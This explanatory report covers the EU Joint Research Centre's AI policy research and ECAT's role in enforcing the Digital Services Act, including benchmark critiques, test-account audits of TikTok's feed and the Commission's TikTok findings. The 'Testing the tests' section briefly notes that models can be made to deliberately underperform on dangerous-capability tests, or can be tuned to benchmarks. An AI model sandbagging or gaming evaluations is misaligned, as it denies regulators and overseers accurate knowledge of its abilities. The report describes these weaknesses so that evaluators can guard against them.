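Hupont and colleagues based these classifications on their reading of a draft. *Legal and ethical implications of AI-based crowd analysis* records that the Council adopted the final Act in May 2024. Lawmakers had changed several of the rules by then. The Act now bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education except for medical or safety reasons, whereas Hupont and colleagues had treated its use in education and recruitment as potentially high-risk. It also requires data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". The list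 of 60 uses still helps show why purpose matters, but it is not a reliable guide to a company's legal duties.

Seville researchers also traced how the meaning of terms such as "AI system", "general-purpose AI" and "foundation model" shifted during negotiations over the Act. They designed "use case cards", a standard form on which a developer records a system's purpose and users so that a reader can work out its likely risk level. JRC researchers also compared existing technical standards with the Act's requirements. A company that follows officially recognised standards can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Many existing standards deal with risks to the organisation that uses AI, while the Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights.

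It is hard to say how much of this shaped the law. The European Commission credits HUMAINT with "scientific contributions to EU AI policies" but does not connect any study to a particular article of the Act. The facial processing study came out 14 months after the proposal, so it cannot have influenced the original risk levels. It could have informed the later negotiations, but the changes in the final text are not evidence that it did.

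### Testing the tests

The team's newest work is about how to evaluate AI systems now that the Act is in force. Under the Act, regulators can use benchmarks to check the accuracy and security of high-risk systems, and to decide which general-purpose models are capable enough to face extra duties.

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. They started with well-known papers, followed citations in both directions, and sorted the criticisms into nine groups. One criticism is that a model may have seen the test questions during training, so a high score reflects memory. Developers can also tune a model to a popular test, or make it deliberately underperform on a test for dangerous abilities. Some safety benchmarks track general ability so closely that a more capable model looks safer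 even when it is not.

The review shows that these problems exist and that researchers in many fields worry about them. It cannot show how common the problems are, because Eriksson and colleagues chose publications whose main subject was criticism. They advised policymakers to examine benchmarks as strictly as the models themselves. Most of the tests they discuss use text and are run once, which leaves out much of what HUMAINT had studied earlier, such as how people respond to a system's advice.

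David Fernández Llorca, who co-wrote the review, presented it at a conference in Seville in December 2025. The European Commission (2025) listed two other talks from the team, one on AI's role in scientific research and one by a visiting scientist, Raquel Fernández, on whether language models can replace human judges in 20 evaluation tasks.

Gómez and Fernández Llorca then co-wrote *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), on how to keep the testing of AI models in proportion to their risks. Their co-authors included Commission AI Office staff and specialists from outside organisations such as METR, a Californian group that tests advanced models. The paper grew out of a community of evaluators that the AI Office brings together in workshops. All the authors wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper is not Commission policy, but the collaboration puts the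 Seville researchers in direct contact with the officials who supervise general-purpose models.

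## Inspecting online platforms: the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency

HUMAINT's researchers worked with volunteers, public records and published papers. A social media company's recommender system is harder to study, because the company keeps the algorithm and most of the data on what people watch private. The Digital Services Act (DSA) lets the Commission demand both, but the Commission needed scientists who could understand them.

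The European Commission opened ECAT in Seville on 18 April 2023. In *DSA enforcement* (2023), it promised a team of data scientists, AI specialists, social scientists and lawyers who would analyse companies' risk reports, evaluate algorithms and carry out inspections when the Commission required them.

ECAT's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency* (2026) groups the centre's work into three tasks: assessing platforms and supporting investigations, researching the long-term effects of algorithms on society, and building networks with other researchers, public bodies and companies. DG CONNECT can also send ECAT requests. The centre's page gives no separate staff numbers for Seville, Ispra and Brussels.

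### Staff and money

ECAT had 35 full-time staff in late 2024. The newest public figures, in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), cover the cost of enforcing the DSA in 2025. The Commission spent €46.1 million, of which very large platforms and search engines paid €42.6 million through a compulsory supervisory fee. ECAT received €1 million of the fee money for technical and scientific support. The EU's intellectual property office received €5 million for its own expertise.

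The €1 million is probably not ECAT's whole budget. The Commission's cheapest category of staff cost an average of €126,839 per person in 2025, so 35 people would have cost at least €4.4 million. The JRC presumably pays for the rest.

The fees also paid for the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff across DSA supervision. In 2025 the Commission spent €15.7 million less than the €58.2 million of fee money it had expected to spend, partly because it hired people later than planned. Recruitment therefore seems to have limited DSA enforcement as a whole more than money did. The Commission charged platforms another €54.8 million for 2026. They all paid on time, although Meta, TikTok, Google, Amazon and others are contesting fee decisions in court.

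### From risk report to fine

A DSA case can take years, and ECAT can help with only some of the steps. The steps below are in their typical order, although the Commission can ask for information or run tests at several points.

| Step | What happens | What ECAT can do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The company assesses the systemic risks of its service and chooses safeguards | Analyse the company's report |
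| Outside audit | An independent auditor checks the company's compliance | Nothing in the audit itself |
| Information requests | The Commission asks for data, documents and explanations | Help to write the technical questions |
| Formal proceedings | The Commission opens a case | Advise; only the Commission decides |
| Inspections and tests | Investigators examine how the service works | Test algorithms and support inspections |
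| Preliminary findings | The Commission gives its provisional view, and the company can see the evidence and reply | Supply technical evidence; only the Commission adopts the findings |
| Outcome | The Commission accepts binding promises, imposes a fine or closes the case | Advise; only the Commission decides |

A fine can reach 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. By the end of 2025 the Commission had opened 19 formal proceedings. That year it sent more than 80 information requests and seven sets of preliminary findings, made promises by the online marketplace AliExpress legally binding, and fined the social network X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA.

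### Reading a company's own assessment

Investigators can begin with a platform's risk report. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) shows how much a careful reader can learn from TikTok's report for 2025. In it, TikTok accepted that its "For You" feed, which picks videos for each user, may narrow what people see, and that watching similar videos repeatedly may harm wellbeing even if every video follows the rules.

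TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", software meant to avoid recommending similar videos in a row. The company did not disclose how much repetition the software allows. It rated the risk as medium-high without safeguards and medium with them, and supported the lower rating with removal figures for videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that follow the rules, and as Isola points out, removal figures cannot show whether a user still gets repeated videos on the same sad theme.

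A careless assessment can itself break the DSA, so a weak report matters legally even though it does not prove that the feed is harmful. Investigators need other evidence to find out what the feed does.

Internal data can show what real users watched and for how long, and internal documents can show what the company knew. But the company produces this material itself, so test accounts give investigators a separate check on it.

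### Testing a feed with invented users

A researcher creates an account, has a person or program use it in a fixed way, and records what the platform recommends. The researcher also runs a control account that differs only in the behaviour under study.

A hypothetical test uses two accounts to check whether watching sad videos leads to more of them in the feed. Both feeds start with 10% sad videos. The first account watches the sad videos to the end and skips the others, while the control account treats all videos alike. After a week, sad videos make up 40% of the first account's feed and 12% of the control's.

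effect of watching = (40 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 28 percentage points

The control's 2-point rise may come from something that affected everyone, such as a celebrity's death, so the researcher subtracts it. The remaining 28 points are the estimated effect of the watching.

One pair of accounts is not enough, because recommender systems include some randomness and accounts that behave identically can receive different videos. A 28-point gap is large if identical accounts usually end up about 3 points apart, but if they often end up 25 points apart, the researcher needs many more pairs before attributing the gap to what the accounts watched. Someone also has to decide which videos count as sad. The test measures exposure, so showing that the videos harm people requires separate psychological evidence.

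For its newsletter, ECAT (2024) interviewed Debbie Ging of Dublin City University about a study that used fake accounts of young men on TikTok and YouTube Shorts. Every account, including those that had shown only general "male" interests, received misogynistic or other toxic videos within 26 minutes. Such videos made up 34.7% of the recommendations on TikTok and 61.5% on YouTube Shorts. These percentages describe the test accounts, and real boys may scroll and search differently.

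### Why these audits age badly

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat earlier test-account studies of the "For You" feed. The work took about nine person-months over a five-month period. The published code for one earlier study lacked essential parts, and the link to another study's code did not work. TikTok had also changed its website, so the team had to rewrite the software that controlled the accounts.

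The researchers ran pairs of accounts in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after one of the original studies. Each account usually went through four sessions of 250 videos, with about a day between sessions. In each pair, one account was the control and the other liked videos, followed creators, watched some videos for longer or appeared to be in another country.

Several results had changed since the earlier studies, which had found that following a creator influenced recommendations most and that watching more than 75% of a video added little. Mosnar and colleagues found that watching had the most influence, and that its effect was strongest when an account watched a video four times over. Some findings held up, including the share of recommended videos that matched an account's interests, which was about 36%, within the earlier range of 30% to 50%.

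A researcher could also honestly report either a huge or a moderate effect of location from the same recordings, depending on the measure of similarity. Suppose two videos have ten different hashtags between them and share two. A strict measure rates them 20% similar, while a lenient one counts any shared hashtag as a full match. On the strict measure, most accounts outside the United States had feeds very unlike those of the American controls. On the lenient one, the similarity was about 65%, compared with 80% to 90% among the controls.

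TikTok banned five of the accounts towards the end of the experiment and 15 more afterwards. When the team requested the data TikTok held on the accounts, the viewing history matched almost exactly, but most of the likes and follows were missing. The recommender system may never have received them, which makes the comparison between liking and watching doubtful.

Test accounts are still useful, since the team reached the same conclusions when it repeated some tests within a short period. But it could not tell how far the longer-term changes came from TikTok's algorithm, the videos available or flaws in the earlier studies. A regulator's case may last longer than the version of the feed it tested, so it makes sense for the regulator to repeat the tests and keep full records.

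### The TikTok case

The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to Matheson's *EU Commission finds platform’s ‘addictive design’ breaches DSA* (2026). It issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026.

The findings of 6 February were about addictive design, including endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the recommender system. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission criticised TikTok for ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and for screen-time tools it considered too easy to dismiss. Its evidence included TikTok's risk reports, internal data, answers to information requests, published research and interviews with addiction experts. Daher's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026) reports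 the company's reply.

On 24 July the Commission turned to minors' accounts. Minors can make their accounts public, which lets people without a TikTok account see their videos, and TikTok can recommend the videos of 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. In *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission asks for a default setting that shows minors' videos only to people they have accepted. Foo (2026) reported for Reuters that TikTok promised to review the findings and work constructively with the Commission. This part of the case needed less technical investigation, since anyone can check an app's privacy settings.

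The findings of 6 November required much more. They concern "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* covers TikTok's assessment of this risk and its safeguards against it.

*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) gives the fullest account of the investigation. Officials obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because the alleged harm comes from repetition. They concluded that dispersion did not work, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button lost its effect after a while. One official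 told reporters that the team had enough information without the exact algorithm.

The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos and rely instead on what users explicitly ask for, according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", saying they distorted how its platform works and that users have direct control over what they see. The company can still contest the evidence before any decision. Neither TikTok nor its parent company, ByteDance, publishes its worldwide revenue, so outsiders cannot calculate the maximum fine.

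Mosnar and colleagues found in early 2025 that watching was the strongest signal they tested. This supports the focus on viewing time, but only modestly, given their missing likes and follows. The Commission's own tests could provide much stronger evidence, but officials keep the methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for them. Outsiders therefore can't check how the investigators chose the 20,000 videos or whether they used control accounts. TikTok has a right to examine the evidence, so the most informed criticism will come from TikTok itself, which has the most to lose.

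Officials told reporters that the investigation directly inspired a rule in the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. The rule would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals, such as viewing time, when they recommend content to children.

### What the public record shows about ECAT's part

Neither the Commission's online summaries of the three findings nor Martin's account of the November investigation mentions ECAT, although Martin describes the kind of work ECAT exists to do.

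ECAT reported in its August 2024 newsletter that its team was contributing to case investigations. The same issue introduced Astrid Bertrand, a staff member who was collecting scientific evidence on social media addiction and on design features that might reduce it, and working on how algorithms may raise the risk of self-harm. These subjects are close to the February and November findings, but the newsletter does not connect her work to TikTok. The Commission has not said how much it used ECAT in the TikTok case, and may have used it heavily or hardly at all.

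### Research that ECAT can publish

ECAT (2025) announced in October that its scientists had won the best paper award at RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems. Giovanni De Toni of the Italian institute FBK led the research, which produced the first method shown to limit unwanted recommendations using yes-or-no feedback from users, according to FBK's *Brand new award MobS unit*.

The method uses a statistical technique called conformal risk control. In a simplified version, a platform asks a sample of users which videos they did not want. A model predicts how likely each user is to reject a video, and a filter hides the videos above a cut-off. The platform then chooses a cut-off that satisfies this condition:

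(sum of the users' unwanted shares + 1) / (number of users + 1) ≤ target

A user's unwanted share is the fraction of unwanted videos that would get through the filter. The added 1 in the top line allows for the worst case, a new user who wants none of the videos. In an invented example with 999 users and a target of 5%, the shares can total at most 49, an average of about 4.9%. New users will then get at most 5% unwanted videos on average, provided they resemble the sample.

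This is a promising answer to the complaint that TikTok's "not interested" button stops working. But 5% is an average, so some users may still get far more. Harmful videos also aren't always unwanted, since a teenager absorbed in videos about extreme dieting may not reject any of them.

Other recent work is less mathematical. ECAT lists publications that help platforms identify risks and possible safeguards, and others on the opportunities social media gives young people. The JRC is also studying how adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots for emotional support and life advice.

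### Opening platform data to other researchers

The DSA lets researchers request data from the largest services to study systemic risks, though universities cannot inspect a platform as the Commission can. The JRC tutorial *Data Access for Recommender Systems Research* introduces the data access rules, which cover public and private data. ECAT advises on access procedures and aims to become a hub for the resulting research.

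Such data could solve part of the problem that Mosnar and colleagues faced. For example, a record of which videos were available would help researchers distinguish a change in content from a change in the algorithm. However, access depends on the companies' cooperation, and in 2024 the Commission preliminarily found that X had failed to give researchers the access the law requires.

ECAT scheduled its third annual research workshop, for about 90 people, for 25 November 2026 in Seville. The subject was how generative AI changes the risks of platforms and search engines, for instance by making recommendations more personal or more addictive. In its call for contributions, ECAT (2026) gave priority to work on generative AI and to studies that had used the DSA's data access rules or its other transparency tools.

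### Pay, secrecy and independence

Clara Helming of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, told FedScoop in 2024 that salaries at ECAT do not attract people from technology companies. She said the centre seemed to employ mostly former academics. She found its published papers useful but not groundbreaking, and said they did not draw on its privileged access to platforms, possibly for legal reasons.

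The 2025 award weakens the complaint about originality but not the point about access, because a method for filtering recommendations does not show what ECAT has found inside a platform. ECAT's small size is also a problem. By December 2025 the Commission supervised 22 platforms and two search engines. If the centre was still the size it had been a year earlier, it had fewer than two full-time staff for each, and those staff also do research.

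ECAT's staff gave FedScoop a different account of their difficulties. One researcher said the biggest was finding practical ways to evaluate algorithms when no standard methods exist. Another cited the industry's speed and the law's lack of precedent. The centre said it had learned to adapt its approach to each organisation it studies. These accounts reasonably explain why the work is hard, but they don't show that 35 people are enough to do it.

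The poor record of published audits shows why other researchers need to see methods and data, but ECAT cannot share them freely during an investigation. The Commission could publish more once a case is closed, though this could help platforms prepare for the next one.

ECAT is part of the Commission, whose political leaders decide whether to fine powerful foreign companies. If they dropped a case that ECAT's scientists had advised them to pursue, confidentiality might prevent the public from finding out. An independent centre could speak more freely, but it might lose the access to confidential evidence that makes ECAT useful.

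Helming saw an advantage in having scientists in the same building as the people who support investigations. A specialist in recommender systems can tell an investigator which records to request from a company and notice when the company's reply is incomplete.
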